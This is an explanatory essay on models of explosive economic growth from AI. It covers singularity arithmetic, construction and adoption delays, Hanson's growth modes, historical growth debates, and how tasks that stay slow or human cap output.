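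Ord restates the idea in steps. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. Researchers who run on the new machines think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. Speed doesn't have to double with each generation for this to happen. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the generation times are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. If it is only n times as fast, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity, so there is no singularity.

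All these versions assume that faster thinking shortens the whole loop. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 18 months of design by researchers and six months of chipmaking in a factory, and that faster researchers shorten only the design. The doublings then take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months, and eventually just over six months. After four years, when computer speed becomes infinite in Ord's version, this version has completed two doublings. After ten years it has completed about 14, so computers are roughly 16,000 times as fast as at the start. Growth has risen from 41% a year to nearly 300% a year, and it stays there as long as chipmaking takes six months.

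### Steps are harmless, fixed delays are not

Roodman's explanation mixes the idea that progress comes in lumps with the idea that each lump takes time to have an effect. Later work separates the two, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models both.

In their first model, ideas arrive at random moments, and each multiplies the capability of AI by the same factor. More capable AI finds ideas more often. The researchers set AI capability to double initially about every 4.5 months, which makes it infinite after 16.7 months in the smooth equation. The average date is the same if each idea improves AI by only 1%. If each idea doubles capability, the average is 19 months, with a 90% range from about 10 to 32. Such large steps make the date uncertain, but capability is still certain to reach infinity in the model, because each wait is on average 24% shorter than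 the one before and the waits therefore add up to a finite total, as Ord's theorem requires.

In another model, Li and colleagues assume that an improved AI system begins to help with research only after a fixed delay. The infinity then disappears, however strong the feedback. If the delay is three months, for example, systems that existed at the start do all the research during the first three months, so progress is finite. Progress in the next three months depends only on that finite progress, so it is finite too, and the same is true of each later period.

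Adding a delay removes the infinity but barely slows growth in the model. With the same values and a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that pace, systems go from a million times as capable as the first one to a trillion times as capable in 6.4 months, and to 10²⁴ times as capable in another 6.4.

Ord obtains the same result with a simpler equation, ẏ(t) = f(y(t − T)), in which growth today depends on the level of y a time T earlier. A constant T rules out a singularity, but a T that shrinks to zero fast enough allows one. The result also requires the delay to apply to all the feedback. Li and colleagues caution that their proof does not cover a system with an additional, instantaneous channel. If better software could improve itself instantly and this loop were strong enough on its own, a three-year wait for chips would not prevent a singularity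 in the equations.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a limit on the speed of growth from a similar delay. R measures how much an improvement helps later research relative to how much harder further progress becomes. If R is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. Adding staff or computing power makes it grow faster, but it can't grow by more than a factor of R per cycle. With R at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year, and halving the cycle raises it to about 5. Once a laboratory is close to the limit, shortening the cycle speeds up growth more than adding resources does.

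### The phases Ord expects

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, and he describes what would happen if they fell a long way and then stopped. At first, human researchers set the pace and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the research, each generation gets shorter, so the growth rate itself rises. A hyperbola could fit this period well. When generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than at first. Finally, capability approaches some ceiling, making the whole path an S-curve.

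The fast exponential in the third phase depends on Ord's stated assumption that every generation improves AI by the same proportion. If each generation added the same amount instead, growth would become linear. If the proportion kept rising, growth would keep accelerating despite the minimum generation time, as in the table for ẏ = y². A minimum generation time alone rules out infinite growth in finite time, but it limits the growth rate only if there is also a limit to how much one generation can improve AI.

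Such a limit is easy to believe for physical production, because people can invest no more than the economy produces and a factory has a maximum output. The limit is less obvious for ideas, because one discovery can improve every machine at once. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions in finite systems to lower growth rates long before a singularity. They add that nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research, which has only just begun.

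### How long real loops take

Ord's rough estimates of generation times range over many orders of magnitude. Finding a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, could take decades. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, takes months. Rewriting a scaffold, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, can take seconds. But improving the scaffold without changing the model soon stops helping, so Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements first.

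Physical construction is slow by comparison. A solar farm can go up in about a year, and a gas-fired power station in two or three. Chip factories usually take two to four years and nuclear reactors often six to ten, and permits can add years to any of these. Once a chip factory is running, it takes roughly three months to turn a silicon wafer into finished chips. Engineers began developing extreme ultraviolet lithography in the 1980s, and manufacturers first used it to mass-produce chips around 2019.

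Few of these times are fixed by nature. During the Second World War, American shipyards cut the average time to build a Liberty cargo ship from about 230 days to about 42 by prefabricating large sections and learning from repetition. Genewein and colleagues mention a more recent case, in which AI helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks. Li and colleagues report that by August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. But this figure measures how much work agents do, and a laboratory can run more agents without finishing its next model any sooner.

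Long physical delays have not prevented fast growth in AI. According to Genewein and colleagues, better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these multiply the effective supply of computing power about tenfold a year. Hardware, which has the slowest loop, improves more slowly than algorithms do. Spending can grow this fast without a short generation time, but it cannot keep this pace once AI takes up a large share of the economy.

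New technologies also take time to spread. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examines 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, though newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Even once a technology is available, firms must reorganise before they benefit from it. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) puts this delay at 20 to 30 years for the most important technologies, citing the economic historian Paul David's work on electric power. For a firm that adopts AI, it assumes that costs come in the first 12 to 18 months and most of the value between the second and fourth years.

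People have taken up AI unusually quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) contrasts its adoption with the slower spread of personal computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. But economic effects can lag behind use. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, many of these workers used chatbots, but the study found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Its data predate AI agents that can complete long tasks alone, so they are better evidence about the start of the lag than about how long it will last.

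A lag in adoption affects the growth rate only if it is inside the feedback loop. If the leading economy grows by 3% a year, a country that copies everything it does with a 45-year delay has about a quarter of its output per person but grows just as fast. If the leader grows by 30% a year, the follower has less than a hundred-thousandth of its output per person. Almost all of GWP would then come from the places that adopt first, and slow adoption elsewhere would hardly affect the total. The delay would matter a great deal, however, if the leader needed the follower's minerals, factories or customers.

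### How much a delay slows growth

A delay matters when the economy grows a lot before the delay is over. A simple model makes this precise. Suppose that output is proportional to capital, that people invest a fixed share of it, and that each project begins to produce D years after they pay for it. Growth then settles at the rate g that solves

g = a e^(−gD)

where a is the rate without any delay, and both are continuously compounded. The factor e^(−gD) is there because the projects that open today were paid for by the smaller economy of D years ago. The table converts the results to ordinary annual rates.

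| Delay | 3% without delay | 30% without delay | 300% without delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0% | 28% | 189% |
| 1 year | 2.9% | 24% | 100% |
| 3 years | 2.8% | 18% | 50% |
| 10 years | 2.4% | 10% | 22% |

At 3% growth, even a ten-year delay has little effect, which helps explain why economists have usually been able to ignore construction times. But a three-year delay cuts 30% growth by almost half, and a one-year delay cuts 300% growth by two thirds.

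These figures assume that builders pay the whole cost on the first day. If they spend it evenly over three years, the average delay is about half as long. People could also keep the original growth rate by investing more. They would have to multiply the share of output they invest by the factor by which the economy grows during the delay. Erdil and Besiroglu's economy of digital workers, described earlier, grows by 30% a year when it invests 20% of its output. With a three-year delay, it would have to invest 44% to grow as fast.

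Investment cannot exceed total output, so each growth rate has a longest possible delay. If investing a fifth of output would be enough without a delay, the longest possible delay is 54 years for growth of 3% a year, about six years for 30%, and 14 months for 300%. At these limits people would consume nothing, so the practical limits are shorter.

The delays we see today would therefore make 30% growth harder but not impossible. Nuclear reactors would take too long to build, but solar farms, gas plants and most factories could be built fast enough. A slow transition doesn't rule out such growth either. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation takes 20 years and the economy then grows by 18% a year. It also quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks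 that growth could reach 30% a year or more, and "quite possibly multiple doublings a year".

An economy that doubles twice a year grows by 300% a year, and today's construction times are far too long for that. A chip factory that takes three years to build would open in an economy 64 times as large as when construction began. Growth this fast would require either factories that builders can finish in a few months or software improvements large enough to multiply what existing factories and chips can produce.

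## Changes of kind: new technologies and new eras of growth

Finishing chip factories in months, rather than years, might require different machines, materials and skills, as railways did when they replaced mail coaches. Growth equations describe an economy by its amounts of output, capital, labour and technology. Several economists have argued that amounts cannot capture this kind of change. If they are right, an equation that fits one era could fail in the next, and growth could be faster or slower than the equation implies.

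### What numbers leave out

Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, which dominated British economics in the early twentieth century, has the motto *Natura non facit saltum* ("nature makes no leaps"). Marshall defended the motto by arguing that an inventor or financier of genius may seem to transform an economy suddenly, but usually does little more than complete a broad movement that began long before (quoted in Nei 1990, *The Challenge to Marshallian Orthodoxy*).

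The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter replied in 1908 that human culture, and knowledge in particular, does advance by leaps, with periods of stagnation between them. In *The Theory of Economic Development*, Schumpeter (1934) defined development as a change that arises within the economy and moves it to a state it could not have reached "by infinitesimal steps". For example, he wrote that adding any number of mail coaches would never produce a railway.

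Schumpeter accepted that much economic change is gradual. A small shop can become a department store through many small adjustments, and he thought existing theory could handle that. He focused on "new combinations": new goods, production methods, markets, sources of materials and forms of organisation. New firms usually introduce them. The owners of stagecoaches, for example, seldom build railways. These new firms use borrowed money to bid workers and materials away from older uses.

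A growth model would count the railway as a rise in technology, because the same labour and capital now carry more goods. That works as a measurement after the event, if we can compare the value of old and new goods. But the important inputs can change along with the level of technology, as when railways needed coal, iron and engineers instead of the horses and oats that coaches needed. The strength of the feedback between output and growth can change too, but the equation ẏ = sy^(1+B) keeps s and B fixed.

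Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who worked with Schumpeter at Harvard in the 1930s, raised a more general objection in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). Many of the concepts we use to describe societies lack the sharp boundaries that numbers have. A country can be a democracy in some respects and not in others, and no exact line separates a workshop from a factory. Georgescu-Roegen held that evolution happens in these blurred zones, where one thing is turning into another. A variable in an equation can only increase or decrease, not turn into something else, because the modeller has to decide in advance what it measures.

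Arthur (2023) argues in *Economics in nouns and verbs* that algebra restricts economists to quantitative nouns, such as a price or a stock of capital, so their theories leave out processes like formation and creation. He proposes algorithms as a remedy, because a step-by-step procedure can contain verbs. For example, he and Wolfgang Polak published an experiment in 2006 in which a program started with one simple logic gate, joined existing circuits at random, and kept any combination that met one of a list of needs. It eventually built complicated circuits, including one that adds binary numbers, but only after it had found simpler ones to use as parts. Nobody could have predicted the adder from an equation for the number of circuits.

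These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can predict the next technology from a growth equation. Forecasting total output may still be possible, just as an insurance company can estimate fairly well how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

### When jumps average out

In 1992, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned Schumpeter's picture into a growth model. Innovations arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each multiplies productivity by γ and makes its predecessor obsolete. λ increases with the number of researchers. Over t years, the logarithm of productivity rises by λt ln γ on average, with a standard deviation of √(λt) ln γ. The relative uncertainty, the standard deviation divided by the average, is therefore 1/√(λt), where λt is the expected number of innovations.

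Suppose output would grow eightfold over a century, or 2.1% a year, if the expected number of innovations occurred. If that number is 10,000, each innovation raises output by about 0.02%. Output then has a 95% chance of growing between 7.7-fold and 8.3-fold over the century, and growth in most years is between 1.7% and 2.5%. If the expected number is three, each innovation doubles output. Output then has a 5% chance of not growing at all over the century and an 8% chance of growing at least 64-fold. Growth is zero in nearly every year and 100% in a few.

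Schumpeter could therefore be right about every railway, and a smooth curve could still fit the total. But this averaging requires many independent innovations of similar importance. If 10,000 industries each contribute an uncertain amount to growth, with a standard deviation as large as the average, and the industries are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 1% of its average. If every pair of industries has a correlation of just 0.01, it is 10%, and adding more industries hardly reduces it. Electricity and computers changed so many industries at once that some correlation seems certain.

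Innovations also fail to average out into smooth growth when their effects are very unequal. Suppose the probability that an innovation's effect exceeds x is proportional to 1/√x. Then the total effect of 10,000 innovations is, on average, only about twice that of the largest one. In the online discussion of Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), one commenter used this idea to defend the traditional story of a few great revolutions. The commenter argued that although there may be countless small bursts of progress, a handful explain most of history if their sizes vary enough.

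Even where averaging over many small innovations works, it only smooths growth around the current rate of innovation. The printing press and organised research changed that rate by making later innovations more frequent. After a change like that, the average growth path itself bends, no matter how many small innovations contribute to it.

### Models with more than one era

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson includes the breaks in his growth equation. He describes world output since two million BCE as a series of economies, each starting very small inside the one before and growing exponentially.

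The simplest version adds the exponentials together. Suppose an old economy doubles every 900 years and a new one inside it doubles every 15. When the new one makes up 0.1% of output, the total grows by 0.08% a year, about the same as before. Total growth rises to 0.12% when the new economy's share is 1%, 0.5% when it is 10%, and 2.4% when it is half. The new economy takes only a century to go from 1% of the total to half. Someone who measured only the total would see a sudden acceleration, even though both parts grew at constant rates throughout.

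In the version that Hanson prefers, a further number, a, controls how abrupt each transition is. If x is the old economy and y the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The total's growth rate is a weighted average of the two growth rates, with weights proportional to x^a and y^a. The weight shifts to whichever economy is bigger, suddenly when a is large and very slowly when a is close to zero.

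| Mode | Doubling time | Overtakes the previous mode | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

Hanson suggests that the change to farming was sharp because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, and that the change to industry was gradual because industry and farming helped each other. On this view, faster modes of growth did not appear earlier because each requires an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology.

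This version has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 1.8% for a sum of four exponentials and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. Hanson's models have an advantage in this comparison because they have eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has three. They do less well on the harder test of forecasting the twentieth century from data up to 1900. Output grew 37-fold, while the sum of four exponentials predicts 35-fold growth and the preferred version predicts 22-fold. The preferred version also gives the farming and industrial modes equal weight in 2020, which implies growth of 5.7% a year, about twice the actual rate in 2019.

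In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson argues that farming arrived about as smoothly as industry did, with growth picking up from around 100,000 years ago. He cites a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with many artefacts typical of much later sites. Such early beginnings support a gradual transition and fit badly with the sharp one in the table.

Hanson's modes start at whatever size and growth rate fit the data best. Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (2002) derives the timing of the industrial revolution from the choices of firms. Firms can use a traditional technology, which needs land, or an industrial one, which needs only labour and capital. Both improve steadily. The cost of making one unit with the industrial technology is

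(r/θ)^θ (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ) / A

where r is the cost of renting capital, w the wage, θ capital's share of costs and A the level of industrial technology. Firms ignore this technology as long as the traditional one is cheaper. Meanwhile population growth absorbs any gains from farming, so wages stay flat while A keeps rising. If industrial production starts out 20 times too expensive and A improves by 1% a year, no firm uses it for 300 years. When firms finally adopt it, land no longer limits growth and incomes start to rise.

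Output statistics from those 300 years would contain no sign of what was coming, because a technology has no effect on the economy until it is used. The damping terms discussed earlier, by contrast, have at least a tiny effect even when the economy is small.

In Galor and Weil's theory, technical progress makes education more valuable, and a growing population speeds up that progress. While the population is small, the economy has a stable equilibrium with slow progress and little schooling, to which it returns after any small disturbance. As the population slowly rises, this equilibrium disappears. The theory does not need a second technology that is available but not yet in use.

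The equation ẋ = x² + r shows how that can happen. When r is −0.01, x settles at −0.1 and returns there after a small push. As r gradually increases, this resting point moves towards zero. Once r is positive, there is no resting point and x grows to infinity, so a smooth change in r has produced an abrupt change in x. In Galor and Weil's theory, the economy instead moves to another resting point, with more schooling, smaller families and sustained growth.

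Roodman considers theirs perhaps the most comprehensive theory of this kind, because it can explain the long era of subsistence, the industrial revolution and the later fall in fertility. Other models also aim to reproduce the whole sequence. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) tries to match both the thousands of years in which living standards hardly rose and the growth that followed. Roodman credits Jones with the most thorough attempt to match such a model to historical data.

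So equations can represent a change of era, but Schumpeter's complaint still has some force, because the economists who wrote these equations already knew which eras to include.

### Did growth break with its past?

Roodman tested whether the industrial revolution could have been good luck within a single smooth process. For each date, he fitted his equation only to earlier data, simulated 10,000 paths forward, and checked where actual gross world product (GWP) fell among them. GWP in 1820 was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile of the paths based on data up to 1700. GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those simulations included the fast growth of earlier decades. Since 1960, actual GWP has been unusually low compared with the simulated paths.

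If the equation were correct, the 14 percentiles in this test would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100, each unrelated to the one before. The chance of finding three in a row above the 90th would be about 1%. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century economic growth broke with the past. He also runs a related check on the equation fitted to the whole series, with less conclusive results. The percentiles in his preferred version pass a formal test of evenness, but perhaps only because there are so few data points. When he includes every year since 1950, they fail the test.

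The equation does much worse with income per person, which barely changed for millennia and then rose quickly. When Roodman fits it to average world income since 10,000 BCE, the typical simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BCE. When he extends the GWP series back to one million BCE, the equation implies a 98% chance that humanity never takes off. He suspects that the same parameters may not hold both before and after the evolution of language, which would be another change of kind.

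Growth was faster than the equation predicts in the nineteenth century and has been slower since 1960, which is roughly what we would see if the economy had stepped up to a new, fairly constant rate. Garfinkel argues that a one-off transition of this kind explains the record at least as well as a long hyperbola does. A hyperbola would mean that growth had been speeding up for thousands of years before industrialization, and he found almost no evidence of that. As far as he could tell, the population figures that Kremer used for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Archaeologists' estimates of ancient populations from radiocarbon dates do not clearly show a hyperbola either.

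Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took the other side in the discussion, used a calculation to show how much the evidence for early acceleration depends on a few estimates of ancient output. If the economy grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth in the ten thousand years before that. Starting from Roodman's $1.6 billion, the economy of the year 1 would then have been more than a quarter as large as that of 2019. This is far too large, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same reasoning gives roughly hundredfold growth beforehand, which is quite believable. An error of about a factor of two in one figure could therefore create or remove that evidence, and Christiano accepted that errors of this size are likely.

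He still thought continuous acceleration was the better explanation, because it needs fewer adjustable parameters than a series of separate eras and because growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, where the data are best. Garfinkel replied that a transition between two eras could easily take a few centuries and would produce the same pattern. Part of the increase after 1500 may also have come from a single event, the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas.

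Their disagreement about causes is about whether changes average out. Garfinkel listed many ways in which industrial economies differ from farming ones, including fossil fuels, fast transport, widespread schooling and organised research. Christiano replied that a long list makes a sudden break less likely, because separate changes would happen at different times unless something linked them. The economic historian Robert Allen has described one possible link. In Garfinkel's summary, trade made English wages unusually high, and high wages combined with cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable. Work in manufacturing and trade also spread the skills needed to develop the machines further. If Allen is right, these changes were closely linked, and we should expect a sudden break.

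Roodman's main objection is that Garfinkel tested for a B of 1, although any positive B leads to a singularity. Garfinkel's regression on population before 1700 puts the exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5, which rules out 1 but is consistent with both exponential and hyperbolic growth. He gives the result little weight because the data are so poor. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. That seems fair for the period before 1500. Growth has clearly accelerated since then, but the pattern could be either a hyperbola or a step.

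### Another break

If growth has been speeding up all along, with random interruptions, the slower growth since 1960 may be one more interruption. Christiano would put a significant probability on growth accelerating again during each doubling of output, though a lower probability now than in the past because the slowdown has lasted for decades.

Hanson's modes imply a more sudden change. If the next transition speeds up growth as much as an earlier one did, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the preferred version of the model. In the version that sums four exponentials, the doubling time ranges from 18 days to four years. The date of the transition is even less certain. One method puts it in 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which past mode is the guide. Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and three or four transitions can hardly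 support a stronger claim.

Roodman points out that a series of modes would not remove the singularity. If each mode lasts for the same number of doublings and is a hundred times faster than the one before, a mode that lasts 100 years is followed by one that lasts a year, then one of under four days. Infinitely many modes would fit into little more than 101 years. Hanson expects physical limits to end the series much sooner. Even a mode with a "slow" doubling time of two years would multiply output a millionfold in only 40 years.

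On Hansen and Prescott's view, growth stays steady after the switch to industry unless a third technology becomes cheap enough to use. Machines that could replace workers in every job might be such a technology. Firms would adopt them when they cost less than hiring people, and no one could predict the change from earlier GWP figures. The same is true if the industrial revolution was a one-off event, as Garfinkel suspects. He concludes that history gives us less reason to expect explosive growth than it might seem to, though that is not a reason to rule it out. Davidson adds that people who trust none of these models should still assign some probability to explosive growth, because growth has sped up so much in the past.

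A new era might be easier to spot in a small part of the economy than in the total. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. Christiano describes how this could happen with AI. An automated sector that doubles every year or two would add about five percentage points to the growth rate by the time it made up a tenth of the economy, and ten points one doubling later. But fast-growing sectors are common, and Hanson observes that nearly all of them slow once they are large enough for the size of the whole economy to limit them.

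## Tasks and inputs that do not grow with the rest

A fast-growing sector needs supplies and workers from the rest of the economy, and the price of what it sells falls as it outgrows its customers. This can slow growth or stop it, depending on how easily people can replace scarce things with plentiful ones. Modellers assume an answer when they choose a production function, often without discussing it.

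### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how far firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If σ is 0.5 and machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers, firms use about 5% more machines per worker. In the Cobb–Douglas function, σ is always 1. For other values, economists use a function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

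Y = (aX^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)Z^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When the elasticity of substitution σ between two inputs, X and Z, is 0.5, output is Y = 1/(a/X + (1−a)/Z), where a is the weight of X. Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and only X grows.

| X | Output, Cobb–Douglas | Output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2.00 |

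Under Cobb–Douglas, enough X makes up for any shortage of Z, as if a restaurant with one cook could serve any number of guests by buying more ovens. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5 instead, output never exceeds 2, however much X grows. But the two functions give similar results when X only doubles, so data from ordinary times may not be enough to tell which is right.

A ceiling like this exists whenever σ is below 1. Take an economy with many tasks, each with an output of 1, so that total output is also 1. Now let the tasks that make up a share s of costs become infinitely productive. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the infinite outputs add nothing to the sum inside the brackets. Only 1−s is left, and output is

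Y = (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

| Share s that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The slow tasks can be a neglected term, like the damping terms described earlier. Suppose they make up 1% of costs and σ is 0.5. A tenfold improvement in everything else raises output 9.2-fold, so the slow tasks hardly matter. A hundredfold improvement raises it only 50-fold, and a millionfold improvement just under 100-fold.

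The formula assumes that the amount of work going into the slow tasks stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the ceiling in a model of AI research where people move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. The exponent is then −1/(1−σ). If machines take over 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many workers, so with σ at 0.5 the ceiling is 100 instead of 10. At 99%, the ceiling is 10,000, which an economy growing 30% a year would take 35 years to reach.

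### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967, the economist William Baumol described how sectors with slow productivity growth affect an economy. Sectors whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of output, while slower ones, including many services, grow as a share. A string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, gives a more recent example. Baristas in Washington earn about $17 an hour, compared with an average wage of $2 to $3 in India, because the American economy around them is so productive.

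When σ is below 1, the price of a fast-growing product falls by a larger factor than its quantity rises, so people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Each sector's growth counts toward total growth in proportion to its share of spending, so the fast sector contributes less over time. Suppose σ is 0.5 and two sectors start out equal, but one grows by 30% a year and the other by 1%. The whole economy grows by 13.7% in the first year, 2.7% in the eleventh and 1.1% in the twenty-first.

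Computing seems to have followed this pattern. An ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but as the economist Charles Jones remarks in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the share of American business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now widespread. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen as computing got cheaper.

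### Automating one task at a time

Baumol's sectors are either fast or slow, but automation turns slow tasks into fast ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) models this process, assuming that people perform every task machines cannot yet do and that σ is below 1. In this model, each newly automated task raises the share of income that goes to machines, while the growing supply of machines makes their products cheaper and lowers that share.

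If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the same workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and output grows at 1/(1−σ) times that fraction. With σ at 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces steady growth of 2%. In the chapter's simulation, machines end up with about a third of income and people with two thirds, although people do a share of the tasks that approaches zero. An economy can therefore get arbitrarily close to full automation without growing any faster.

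If machines take over every production task, output becomes proportional to capital. The growth rate then rises exponentially as technology improves, though output stays finite at every date. If machines also do all the research, output can reach infinity on a fixed date. Under Cobb–Douglas, this can happen with partial automation. In one example, automating half the tasks in production and half in research is sufficient, provided that output responds strongly enough to better technology.

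Research can run into limits even without human workers, because the easiest discoveries come first. Aghion and colleagues write that AI might be better at finding ideas but would not change which ideas there are to find.

### How slow the weak links could be

Economists often call the scarce tasks "weak links". The idea is related to Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In research, for example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to choose which matrix to invert (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Jones expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

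Jones and Tonetti use a cautious σ of 0.3 to calculate how much infinite productivity in different parts of the economy would raise output. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Tasks that people could do remotely on a computer might account for a third of output, and making all of them infinitely productive would raise output by just under a fifth.

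That gain is small partly because the calculation assumes nothing else changes. If the displaced office workers moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the labour there, the same function would give a rise of about 48%. If investment then increased the capital stock in line with output, the rise would be about 170%. The economy still has a ceiling, but the gain depends far more on whether workers and capital can move than the original calculation suggests.

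Jones and Tonetti begin their forecasts by measuring past automation. They estimate that in American business, machines have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they already had, productivity would have grown at most about an eighth as much by 2023 as it actually did. Most growth came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

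To make these estimates, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate what share of each task machines performed in different years, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people that the data support falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They then let automation produce new ideas, which in turn speed up automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

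Tasks that are never automated eventually make a huge difference, but not for a long time. If 3% of tasks remain human forever, growth in both scenarios ends up at 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slower scenario, though, this economy and one that automates everything follow almost the same path for 75 years, so we could not tell from income figures in those years which economy we were in.

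Between these extremes is an economy in which the human share of tasks falls towards zero without reaching it. Growth in this economy explodes if a number Φ (phi) exceeds 1:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1−σ)) / g

Here h is the yearly improvement of human workers (0.5%), x is the fraction of remaining tasks that firms automate each year, and g is the initial growth rate of total output (3%). In the slower scenario, x is 1.7% and Φ is just below 1, so growth rises slowly towards 19% a year and never explodes. If x were above 1.75%, Φ would exceed 1, and ChatGPT's estimates are surely not precise enough to rule that out. Growth would still accelerate very slowly at first.

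Critics dispute the models' timing more than their equations. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30% because automation will come earlier than they assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint on growth.

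### When the slow tasks run out

The ceiling disappears if machines can do every task, including making more machines. In a review of the economics of this case, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough by itself. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which machines first take over the jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and eventually most jobs. In the model, growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, roughly the rate at which computers improve.

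People might not want machines to do everything, even if machines could. The Foundation for American Innovation's article notes that machines can already pour coffee, yet customers still pay baristas. Such preferences could keep some tasks human and expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that this objection may not take seriously what it would mean for AI to substitute flexibly for people across many tasks. A preference for human baristas would presumably not stop anyone from automating a chip factory, but it could limit how much of the resulting growth reaches services that people value highly.

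Output can also explode without full automation if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli shows how this could happen in AI research with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers. Better AI can perform more of the tasks, which raises the ceiling on research, and do more work per chip, which brings research closer to that ceiling. With σ at 0.61, the paper's calibrated value, reducing the share of tasks that only people can do from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling about 370-fold.

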